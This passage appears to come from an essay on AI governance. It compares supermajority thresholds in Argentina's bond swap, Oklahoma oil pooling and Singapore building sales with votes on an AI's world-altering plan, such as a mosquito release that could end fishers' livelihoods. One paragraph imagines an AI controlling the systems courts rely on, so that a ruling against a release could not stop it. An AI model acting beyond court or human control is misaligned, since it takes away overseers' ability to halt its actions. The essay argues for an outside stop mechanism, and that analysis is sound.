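Equal treatment protects investors who vote against a bond swap because the swap mostly costs people money, and two people with the same bond lose the same amount. In the mosquito case, equal treatment means everyone gets the mosquito, which saves the parents' children but may end the fishers' way of life. A cohesive minority facing a different kind of loss needs a veto or a right, because equal terms don't protect it.

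Bondholders who dislike the likely outcome can also leave before the vote by selling, at a lower price, to someone willing to take the risk. An apartment owner can at least move to another building, though perhaps a worse one. People who object to an AI's plan for the whole world have no comparable way to leave.

Negotiation is also easier among investors because a few large funds can represent much of the debt. In Argentina's talks, three committees represented around 40 to 45% of the eligible bonds, and they still needed more than six months and several rounds of offers to reach a deal. Representing eight billion people would take far more layers, and the fishers might not have a representative at any of them.

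Dissenters in these cases can turn to courts that don't depend on the party they are judging. A New York court can rule against Argentina, and a Singapore court can block a sale. But if an AI runs the systems a court needs to enforce its ruling, the fishers could win their case without stopping the release. The designers would have to give someone the AI doesn't control the practical ability to stop the release, and test that ability before the first vote.

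Most of these decisions also mainly affect people who have a vote. Argentina's deal is a partial exception, since only its creditors voted on the swap, but the country gained from it, saving more than $37 billion over a decade. An AI that changes the wetlands could harm people who are not yet born and so cannot vote.

The thresholds in these cases have also tended to fall. Oklahoma lowered its threshold from 85% to 63% in six years. Opponents had tried to repeal the law in 1947, but by 1951 pooling had raised one field's output by 70,000 barrels a day, and the reduction caused little controversy. Singapore replaced unanimity with 80% for most buildings, and its 2026 bill would allow 65% for the oldest. People may lower a threshold for the good reason that experience has reassured them, or for the bad reason that the people it protected have lost influence. If an AI's first few releases go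 well, many voters will probably want to drop the 90% requirement, even if the next release is riskier.
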